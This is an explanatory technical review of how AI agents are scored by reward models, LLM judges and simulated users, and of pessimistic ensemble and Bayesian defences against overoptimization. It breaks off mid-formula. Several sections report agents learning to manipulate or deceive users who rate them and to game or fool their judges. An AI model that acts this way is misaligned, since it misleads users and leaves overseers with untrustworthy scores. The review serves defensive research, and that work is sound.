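# Scoring AI agents with pessimistic ensembles and uncertainty-aware models of human judgment

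## How a model of a human becomes the judge, and how its errors are exploited

An AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that answers questions or carries out tasks for people. Developers improve an agent by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce outputs that score well. A program can check an arithmetic answer, but for medical advice, essays or conversation the only standard is human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore often build a human model, which predicts how a person would judge an output, and use its prediction as the score.

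Besides cost, another reason to do this is that an agent scored by the person it is talking to can raise its score by manipulating that person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed in simulated experiments that language models trained on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, can learn manipulative strategies that standard evaluations may miss. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a slower, hypothetical version, in which an assistant nudges its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

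An obvious remedy is to take the score from someone the agent never influenced. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggested that a separate human, outside the conversation, evaluate the agent's behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formalized the problem, and one of its solutions scores the agent by what a user would have taught it in a counterfactual world that the agent's actual behaviour cannot affect. Fitting a human model to old judgments and then freezing it is an easy way to approximate this, because nothing the agent does now can alter those judgments. But the model's errors are also fixed, and an agent under optimization has many chances to find them.

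### Reward models, LLM judges and simulated people

The most studied human model is the reward model, a neural network that gives each output a number. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those choices to scores. In the form that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use, the chance that a person prefers answer B to answer A is

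P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every answer for a prompt changes nothing. The score has no natural zero, which becomes a nuisance when one wants to compare the scores of several reward models.

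An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. The prompt often includes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the score is then the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as satisfied.

A simulated person goes further and takes part in the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained such simulators on about 130,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Before each reply, the simulated user produces a private thought and rates the assistant from 1 to 5, and that rating can serve directly as the reward in training. As a reward, it worked about as well as a separate LLM judge, with less than half the computation. However, the ratings only roughly match human opinion. The largest simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with reference ratings, which came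 from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the real conversations.

### Two ways to optimize against a score

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself: it generates answers, the human model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a charge for drifting away from the starting model, so that the objective becomes

maximize: average score − λ × KL(trained agent ‖ starting agent)

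KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained agent's probability of giving an answer and the starting agent's, averaged over the trained agent's answers. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score/λ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. One extra point, deserved or not, makes an answer 2.7 times likelier relative to the others when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times likelier when λ = 0.1.

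Best-of-n leaves the agent alone. It draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the highest. Researchers commonly put its KL distance from the starting agent at

log n − (n − 1)/n

with the natural logarithm, which gives about 2.5 for n = 32. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, an equality. Their counterexample is an agent with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large n grows, best-of-n can do no more than always return the good one, a distance of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula rises without limit. It is close to exact when every single answer is improbable and n is modest, so that the same answer rarely turns up twice.

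### Why selection finds errors

Suppose an agent writes 32 answers of equal quality, and the judge's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The judge is unbiased on an answer picked at random, but best-of-32 picks the answer with the highest error. On average, the judge overrates that answer by about 2.07 points, the expected largest of 32 such draws in a University of Washington table of normal order statistics. With 8 answers, the figure would be 1.42.

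Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*. The option with the best estimate tends to disappoint whoever picks it. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and picking the one with the best estimate leads to an expected disappointment of 0.85. They proposed using Bayesian methods to shrink each estimate before choosing.

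If the answers do differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one selects for both real quality and error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the top-scoring answer of 32 scores about 2.9 points above average, of which about 1.5 are real. This overestimate is disappointing but harmless, since more selection still yields better answers.

Some of a judge's errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n under that judge cannot make results systematically worse. The harm an error does depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimization favours. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) locates the problem where the judge diverges from the real task, because score is easiest to gain there.

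### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurement of what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. The optimizer had no access to the gold score, which they used to check whether the answers were really getting better.

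At first they were. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising, a pattern known as overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the optimized agent is no better than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000.

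Independent normal noise, as in the example of the 32 answers, slows the gain but never reverses it, so it cannot produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a change in the kind of answer the proxy has to score. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes the agent to write answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

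Larger proxies and more data both helped, while a larger agent did not overoptimize noticeably more. The KL penalty helped surprisingly little. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that one should not expect too much of the penalty, because it does not directly correct the reward model's errors and also restrains the agent where a large move would be a real improvement.

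Gao and colleagues favour periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback. This repairs old errors, but it partly gives up the protection from the agent's influence that a frozen judge was meant to provide, because the people whose ratings train the judge now see the agent's outputs.

### Does the effect persist?

When a model is trained against an LLM judge, that judge's scores can keep rising after a stronger judge's scores start to fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade its answers to a separate test set. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22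 points from its peak.

A stronger judge gives much less false credit, but still gives some. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria for which an agent had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, the share grew from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

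Training against a strong judge can also make exploitation harder to detect. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, agents trained against judges that reason before they grade produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Gold-judge scores that never fall during training therefore don't rule out exploitation.

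Simulated people have the same weakness. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that agents trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user kept earning high training rewards while their real competence fell. A simulator with more varied replies was less prone to this problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds overoptimization in reinforcement learning, selection among finished answers, and methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

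More human data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, making the gain 1.4 times as large requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The paper's theory also implies that the largest safe KL distance grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

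### Two kinds of uncertainty, two targets

A model's predictions of human judgment can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data about human judgment would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data one has, such as real disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer answer A, ten votes leave the true share uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and a thousand votes by about 1.5, but the share stays at 60% however many votes are collected. Such splits are common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

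It makes sense for a cautious score to mark an output down for epistemic uncertainty, because that is where the model can have undetected errors. Marking outputs down for aleatoric uncertainty steers the agent away from whatever people disagree about, even where the model predicts exactly how they divide. The two are hard to separate in practice, because noisy labels also slow down learning. When Aouad and colleagues added random choice to their labels, a third of the labels flipped. The peak still grew with data in much the same way, though their law fitted slightly less closely.

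A model of a human can also fail in two ways. It can mispredict what the person would say, or it can correctly predict a judgment that is mistaken about what is good. Gao and colleagues measured only the first failure. They name the second as the main limitation of their work, because labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to match what they want. Freezing the judge does not prevent this second failure, because an accurate model of a person will rate a false answer highly if that answer would have convinced the person.

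Mahmoud and colleagues found a related gap between rubric scores and overall quality. Even with the stronger training judge, frontier models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained agent, while frontier models without the rubric preferred the original one. The trained agent's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Three defences and a common weakness

One defence scores each output with an ensemble of several models of human judgment and uses a deliberately low score, such as the minimum. Another predicts a probability distribution over human judgments instead of a single number, and lowers the score where that distribution is wide. A third penalises the agent for outputs unlike the human model's training data.

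An ensemble can expose an overrated answer when its models err in different ways, because their scores for that answer will disagree. But if every model makes the same mistake, the scores agree and even the lowest is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example, a long-winded reply that failed to respond to the user but that every reward model in the ensemble rated as good. The hardest question for this approach is whether disagreement between models can ever expose an error they all share.

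## Turning several human models into one cautious score

An ensemble gives several scores for each answer, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single number to maximize. The rule for combining the scores matters most when the models disagree. Suppose ten human models score two answers to the same prompt. Eight give answer A a 2 and two give it −1, while all ten give answer B a 1. Most of the models favour A, but if the two low scores are right, A is a bad answer.

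### Rules for combining scores

The mean adds up the scores and divides by the number of members, K. Answer A gets 1.4 and B gets 1, so the mean picks A. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but Coste and colleagues note that it is not a cautious rule, because one member that badly overrates an answer still raises its score. A would be the better choice if each member were equally likely to be right, but optimization undermines that assumption because it favours overrated answers.

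The median is the middle score, here 2 for A. It tolerates a minority of members that are wildly wrong in either direction, and Eisenstein and colleagues use it as a robust estimate of the true reward. In this example, that robustness works against caution because the median discards the two low scores and gives A an even higher score than the mean does.

The minimum, or worst-case score, gives A −1 and so picks B. It prevents overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, and it has no setting to tune. But a single member that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected. The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five would be on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten would be 1.54 below.

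A lower confidence bound takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, in one of two common forms:

mean − c × standard deviation

mean − c × variance

A's scores have a variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard-deviation rule with c = 1 gives A a score of 0.2, and the variance rule with c = ½ gives it 0.68. B's scores have no spread, so B stays at 1 and both rules pick it. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so under the variance rule, a value of c that suits one set of reward models can be far too harsh for another.

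Both forms also penalize an answer when some members score it unusually high. Suppose eight members gave an answer 1 and two gave it 4. The variance would again be 1.44, and the variance rule would score the answer 0.88. It would rank below B, even though every member rates it at least as high as B.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the general form of the cautious score, which is an estimated score minus a multiple of any measure of uncertainty. A single reward model can also supply that measure, so the penalty does not require an ensemble.

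Another option is a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, which is −1 for A. Quantiles can jump with a small change in the chosen percentile. A's 25th percentile is 2, because only a fifth of the members give A a low score. Averaging the worst part of the distribution is smoother, because the result depends on both how low the bad scores are and how many there are. The worst half of A's scores averages 0.8, and the worst 30% averages 0. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk.

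### A single formula behind several rules

These rules began as separate heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that three of them, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, follow from one formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their derivation starts with a probability distribution p over the scores that one answer might deserve. In an ensemble, each member's score gets probability 1/K. An imaginary adversary wants the answer to look bad and may replace p with another distribution, Q. Moving away from p costs the adversary β for every unit of KL divergence. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

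minimum over Q of: average score under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)

For an ensemble, the adversary chooses a weight qᵢ for each member, with the weights adding up to one, to minimize

Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one member to another cannot lower the total any further. The derivative must therefore be the same for every member:

rᵢ + β(log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) = constant

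Solving for the weights gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / C, with C = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β)

So the adversary multiplies each member's weight by a factor that grows exponentially as the member's score falls, and C rescales the weights to add up to one. Taking logarithms, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals −rᵢ/β − log C. The adversary's cost is therefore minus the average score under Q, minus β log C. Adding the average score under Q cancels the first part and leaves

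cautious score = −β log C = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution p. This is the entropic risk measure, another quantity from finance. It never exceeds the mean.

For answer A with β = 1, C is 0.8 × e⁻² + 0.2 × e, or about 0.652, and the score is 0.43. The adversary has raised the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%, which lowers the average from 1.4 to −0.50 and incurs a penalty of 0.93. Answer B's scores are all the same, so shifting weight between them cannot lower the average, and the score stays at 1.

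A smaller β makes the rule more cautious. When β is very large, the penalty for moving weight keeps the adversary's weights almost unchanged, and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty nearly disappears, so the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest scores and the score approaches the minimum. In the example, A beats B only if β is above about 2.24.

To recover the variance penalty, expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

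mean − variance/(2β) + third central moment/(6β²) − …

For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact with c = 1/(2β). A's scores are far from normal, so the two formulas give different results. At β = 1, the variance rule gives 0.68 and the exact formula 0.43, because the disagreement about A consists of a few very low scores. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.60. The variance rule treats the scores as normal, and a normal distribution has no lowest value, so the adversary can put weight on terrible scores that no member gave. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten with two dissenters.

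B scores 1 under every rule, so a rule picks A only if it gives A more than 1:

| Rule | Score for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | A |
| Median | 2 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.2 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance (normal case, β = 1) | 0.68 | B |
| 10th percentile | −1 | B |
| Average of the worst half | 0.8 | B |
| Entropic score, β = 1 | 0.43 | B |
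| Entropic score, β = 0.25 | −0.60 | B |
| Variance rule, β = 0.25 | −1.48 | B |

Despite this failure, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance already has a typical error of about 71%, and estimates of the higher terms are worse. The exact formula is also sensitive to a single very low score when β is small. For heavy-tailed scores, they suggest the tail average instead. A simple safeguard for the variance rule would be to raise any result below the ensemble's lowest score to that score.

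The derivation does not determine how cautious the score should be. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training (written λ above), which leaves one fewer setting to choose and makes the score more cautious when the penalty restrains the agent less. But they acknowledge that β and λ serve different purposes and need not be equal.

Uncertainty alone is also not a reason for caution. The same paper derives an optimistic version of the formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating a high score as evidence that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. At β = 1, this version gives A a score of 1.79, which is above the mean. The reason to use the pessimistic version is the expectation that optimization will exploit the judge's errors, much as an adversary would.

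### Putting the scores on a common scale

These methods assume that a score of 2 means the same thing from every ensemble member. Reward models trained on comparisons do not meet this condition, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows each member's scores to include a different constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median and minimum across members meaningless.

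Suppose one of the eight members that score A higher now scores both answers to this prompt five points lower. It gives A −3 and B −4, so it still scores A one point higher. But these are now the lowest scores in the ensemble for each answer, so the worst-case rule switches to A, and the two dissenters no longer affect the choice. The shift also distorts measures of disagreement. B's variance rises from zero to 2.25, although the gap between the two answers is unchanged for every member. The mean falls by half a point for both answers, so their order doesn't change.

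Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the centre of each prompt's scores towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, already have a fixed zero, so they don't need this correction. LLM judges that grade on a stated scale don't have the free constant either, though a judge stricter than the rest would still set the minimum most of the time.

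The

 choice of which answer to set at zero for every member also matters. Eight members prefer A by one point, and two prefer B by two. Giving B the same score from all ten treats B as the safe answer. If A were set at zero instead, eight members would give B −1 and two would give it +2. A would then look certain and B risky, and A would be chosen because its minimum score is higher. A cautious score built from comparisons therefore measures risk relative to a reference answer.

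A sensible reference point is the kind of answer that the human data cover best. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) subtracts a reference point from every answer's features and suggests using the most common features in the data as a rule of thumb. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from each ensemble member's scores that member's average score for answers to the same prompt in parts of the data it was not trained on.

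Reward models can also use different scales, so Yu and colleagues use a separate set of responses to rescale both the scores and the uncertainties to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A given multiple of the uncertainty is then roughly comparable across reward models.

### What pessimism guarantees

The theoretical case for cautious scores concerns learning from a fixed set of human judgments, with no chance to collect more. It asks how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. An option here can be a single answer or a whole way of answering. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) splits the loss into three parts:

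loss = (true value of the best option − its cautious score)
+ (cautious score of the best option − cautious score of the chosen one)
+ (cautious score of the chosen option − its true value)

The middle part cannot be positive, because the chosen option has the highest cautious score. If cautious scores never exceed true values, the last part cannot be positive either. The loss is then at most the amount by which the best option's cautious score falls below its true value.

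Choosing the option with the highest estimate gives a weaker guarantee than the pessimistic rule, because a large error on any option can lead to a poor choice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with three options. The one with the highest estimate has a wide margin of error and a low true value, so choosing by estimates gives a poor result. The pessimistic rule picks a different option, which is also not the best, but the loss is no larger than the uncertainty about the best one.

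With pessimism, the data only need to cover one good way of answering (single-policy coverage) to guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as that. Guarantees without pessimism typically require all-policy coverage, meaning enough data about everything the agent might do.

Barla and colleagues measure single-policy coverage with a coefficient. For each answer, they square the probability that the good agent gives it and divide by that answer's share of the data. They then sum over answers and average over prompts. If the good agent always gives one answer, the coefficient is 10 when that answer makes up 10% of the data and 100 when it makes up 1%. The bound on the loss grows with the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to the number of comparisons, so an answer that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee.

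Zhu and colleagues proved such a result for reward models. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the answer and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method finds the weights that best explain the choices, then draws a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability. It rates each way of answering by the lowest average score that any weights in the region would give it, which is a lower confidence bound. The penalty for uncertainty is large for answers whose features rarely differed within the compared pairs.

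With d features and n comparisons, the loss from choosing pessimistically shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the data cover the best way of answering. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with that coverage. Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case with four possible answers in which choosing by the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the loss from choosing pessimistically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

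This method does not carry over directly to neural networks whose features change in training. Ensembles are easier to build, and Barla and colleagues proved a guarantee for one. Their method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one language model on each. The models' probabilities imply scores for the answers, so no separate reward model is needed. The final agent gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest centred probability that any member assigns to it, so an answer is likely only if every member rates it highly enough.

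The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, but it holds for a tabular setting, in which prompts and answers form finite lists and nothing learned about one carries over to another. It also requires an ensemble of about 3.5 × log(prompts × answers² / δ) members, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,000 prompts with ten possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 51 members. Each member gets less data as the ensemble grows, which raises the bound on the error, so the best size is the smallest that still makes the score pessimistic. In the paper's experiments with language models, two or three members were enough, which suggests that the formula is a poor guide to practical sizes.

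This method splits the data among the ensemble members. Coste and colleagues instead train every member on all the data and vary only the random seed, because reward models trained on less data are less accurate. The proof does not cover ensembles like theirs because it depends on members whose sampling errors are independent.

### What caution costs

Pessimism relies on good answers resembling the data. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that this reliance has no general justification. When rules are judged by their worst result over all problems with given sample sizes, suitably adjusted optimistic rules do as well as pessimistic ones, and no rule is best on every individual problem. A pessimistic rule does badly when hardly anyone has tried the best option. The paper supports a narrower claim for pessimism, that its loss is comparable to the difficulty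 of predicting the best option's value from the available data.

This is compatible with the result of Zhu and colleagues, who only consider problems where the data cover a good option. That assumption is often fair for a language model that starts out reasonably competent, but it is weaker when the aim is to find answers better than any the human judges have seen.

Too much caution can do harm even when the assumption behind the cautious score holds. The bound on the loss equals the amount by which the score underestimates the best option, so every extra point taken off that option raises the bound by a point. Lowering all the scores equally would do no actual harm, because their order would stay the same. The harm comes from marking down good but unusual answers more than mediocre familiar ones. Yu and colleagues object on these grounds to methods that keep the agent's whole output distribution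 close to its starting point, since these penalize unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that if the first stage of training, on fixed data, is too conservative, the agent can end up exploiting the judge more when it later trains on new outputs.

The guarantee fails if too little caution leaves the chosen answer's score above its true value, because the last of the three parts of the loss then adds to the total. An error that every ensemble member shares has this effect even when the cautious score is the lowest of the members' scores. The proofs exclude such cases by assumption. For instance, Zhu and colleagues assume that their model can represent the true pattern of judgment.

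### When the members are different people

So far, the members have been rival estimates of the same thing, so at most one score for answer A could be right. Members can also represent different people or groups. Suppose eight people value A at 2, two value it at −1, and everyone values B at 1. None of these scores is an error, and more data would not make them agree. Choosing between the mean and the minimum is then a question of fairness. The mean favours A because it gives more total satisfaction, while the minimum favours B because it leaves nobody badly off.

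Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the second view, citing the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the welfare of its worst-off members. Their objective is

maximize: lowest group average − β × KL(trained agent ‖ starting agent)

The group-level objective averages each group's scores over all the agent's answers, then takes the minimum across groups. This is less restrictive than taking the minimum for each answer. Suppose one prompt has an answer worth 3 to the first group and 0 to the second, and another prompt has an answer with those values reversed. Both prompts also have a bland answer worth 1 to each group. Taking the minimum for each answer selects the bland one both times, so each group averages 1. The group-level objective selects the two contested answers, so each group averages 1.5. When the models are rival estimates of one person, taking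 the minimum for each answer makes more sense, because a good result on one prompt does not make up for an exploited error on another.

Developers rarely know the groups in advance, so Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each person to the model that best explains their choices, retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat. During training, each update to the agent uses the reward model of the group that currently has the lowest average reward.

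In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated the users. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the choices of both with 67–70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, worse than guessing. An agent trained on such unbalanced data with a single reward model beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min agent reached 57.5% and 60%, respectively. These tests used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

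The common-scale problem is harder here. When several models estimate one person's judgment, any reasonable shared reference will do, because they all approximate the same true score. When the models represent different groups, setting a zero point means judging when two groups are equally well served, and comparisons within each group contain no information about that. The units are arbitrary too, since the Bradley–Terry formula gives wider score gaps to people who choose more consistently. A group whose scores happen to be low will count as the worst off at every step and determine the direction of the whole training run. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative, notes that balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable and that several reward models are expensive to train.

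An ordinary ensemble trained on everyone's pooled choices does not protect minorities, even if it takes the lowest of its members' scores. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to pooled choices converges on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. If 80% of people prefer A to B, then with enough data all ten members will score A about 1.4 points above B, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 80% chance of choosing A. Because the members agree, the minority's preference for B cannot be detected from their scores.

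## Estimating uncertainty about what a human would judge

An ensemble contains a few estimates of how people judge. Bayesian methods instead start from a range of possible scoring rules and use people's recorded choices to estimate how plausible each one is. This gives a probability distribution over the score an answer deserves, and the low end of that distribution serves as a cautious score.

### From recorded choices to a lower bound

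The calculation has two inputs. The prior gives each scoring rule a probability before any choices come in. The likelihood is the probability that a rule assigns to the choices people really made, which the Bradley–Terry formula supplies. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × product of P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

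In a small example, the only unknown is the lead, meaning how many more points answer A deserves than answer B. It can be −1, 0 or 1, each with a prior probability of one third. Ten people compare the answers and seven choose A. If the true lead is 1, each vote for A has a probability of 0.731 and each vote for B 0.269, so the likelihood is 0.731⁷ × 0.269³, or about 0.00217. A lead of 0 gives 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098, and a lead of −1 gives 0.00004. Rescaling these likelihoods to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 68%, 31% and 1% for leads of 1, 0 and −1.

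The average lead is 0.67. A cautious score instead uses a lower bound, the highest value that the true lead has at least, say, a 95% probability of reaching. Here the bound is 0, because the true lead has a 99% probability of being at least 0 but only a 68% probability of reaching 1. If 28 of 40 people had chosen A, which is the same share, the probability of reaching 1 would be 96% and the bound would rise to 1. That bound would be slightly too high if the true share is 70%, which implies a lead of 0.85. A posterior can concentrate on a wrong value in this way when the right one is not among its candidates.

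A neural network has far too many possible settings to list like this. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) made the calculation practical for agents that play Atari video games. They trained a network to summarize each game state as a short list of features, froze it, and treated only the weights on those features as uncertain. A random search then moved through possible weights, spending more time where the posterior was higher. Checking a new set of weights takes little computation, so the search produced 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

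Their aim was a lower bound on an agent's overall performance:

P(true performance ≥ bound) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Each sampled set of weights implies a figure for the agent's performance, and a low percentile of those figures can serve as the bound. Like the group-level minimum of Chakraborty and colleagues, this is less severe than taking a separate lower bound for each output. Brown and colleagues also propose such bounds as a way to detect agents that exploit the learned score.

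### The Bayesian linear head

Reward models built on language models allow a similar shortcut. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, z, and a final layer (the head) computes the score as a weighted sum of them:

r = θᵀz

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version in which the language model stays fixed and only the weights θ are uncertain. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

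The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the method uses the Laplace approximation. It first finds the best-fitting weights, where the posterior peaks. Close to its peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like an upside-down parabola, and a normal distribution is the one whose logarithm is exactly a parabola. The method therefore replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature. A sharp peak means that the data determine the weights closely. The curvature is

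H = Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons in the data. For each one, d is the difference between the features of the two answers, p is the predicted probability of the choice that people made, and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for close calls. The covariance of the weights is H⁻¹, and because the score is a weighted sum, its standard deviation follows directly:

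u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The cautious score is r − βu, where β sets the degree of caution. (This β and the λ in the prior are unrelated to the KL settings of the earlier sections.)

Suppose the formula is applied to two features, thoroughness and flattery, both measured relative to a reference answer that scores zero. In each of 100 comparisons, one answer is one unit more thorough than the other, and both flatter the user equally. People choose the more thorough answer 73 times. With λ = 1, the best-fitting weight is 0.95 for thoroughness and 0 for flattery. Each comparison adds about 0.20 to the thoroughness entry of H and nothing to the flattery entry. The diagonal entries are therefore 21.1 and 1 for H, and 0.047 and 1 for H⁻¹.

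Now compare two new answers, with β = 1:

| Answer | Thoroughness | Flattery | Score r | Uncertainty u | r − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2.84 | 2.10 | 0.74 |

D has the higher score, but the cautious rule picks C because most of D's uncertainty comes from flattery, which the data contain no evidence about. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would cut C's uncertainty to 0.14 but D's only to 2.01, because the uncertainty about flattery comes entirely from the prior, at 1/√λ points per unit of flattery. The developer's choice of λ therefore determines how heavily the rule penalizes unfamiliar features, and the developer cannot use these comparisons to check whether that choice is right.

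The formula also assigns more uncertainty to an answer that has only one of two features that always appeared together in the data. If the more thorough answer had also been a unit more flattering in all 100 comparisons, the best fit would give each feature a weight of 0.49. An answer with one unit of both would have an uncertainty of 0.22, but one with a unit of flattery alone would have 0.72. Its cautious score would be −0.23, below the reference answer, so an agent could not gain by dropping the thoroughness and keeping the flattery. But a thorough answer without flattery would also get −0.23, because the data don't show which of the two features people liked.

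None of this helps with differences that the features miss. If an answer with an invented citation and an answer with a real one produce nearly the same z, they get nearly the same score and the same small uncertainty, however much people would care about the difference.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend the approach beyond the last layer. They use low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that training adds to the frozen weights throughout a network, and apply the Laplace approximation to these. The score is not a weighted sum of the adapter weights, so they replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the best fit. The gradient g, which records how the score responds to a small change in each weight, then takes the place of z, and the variance of the score is

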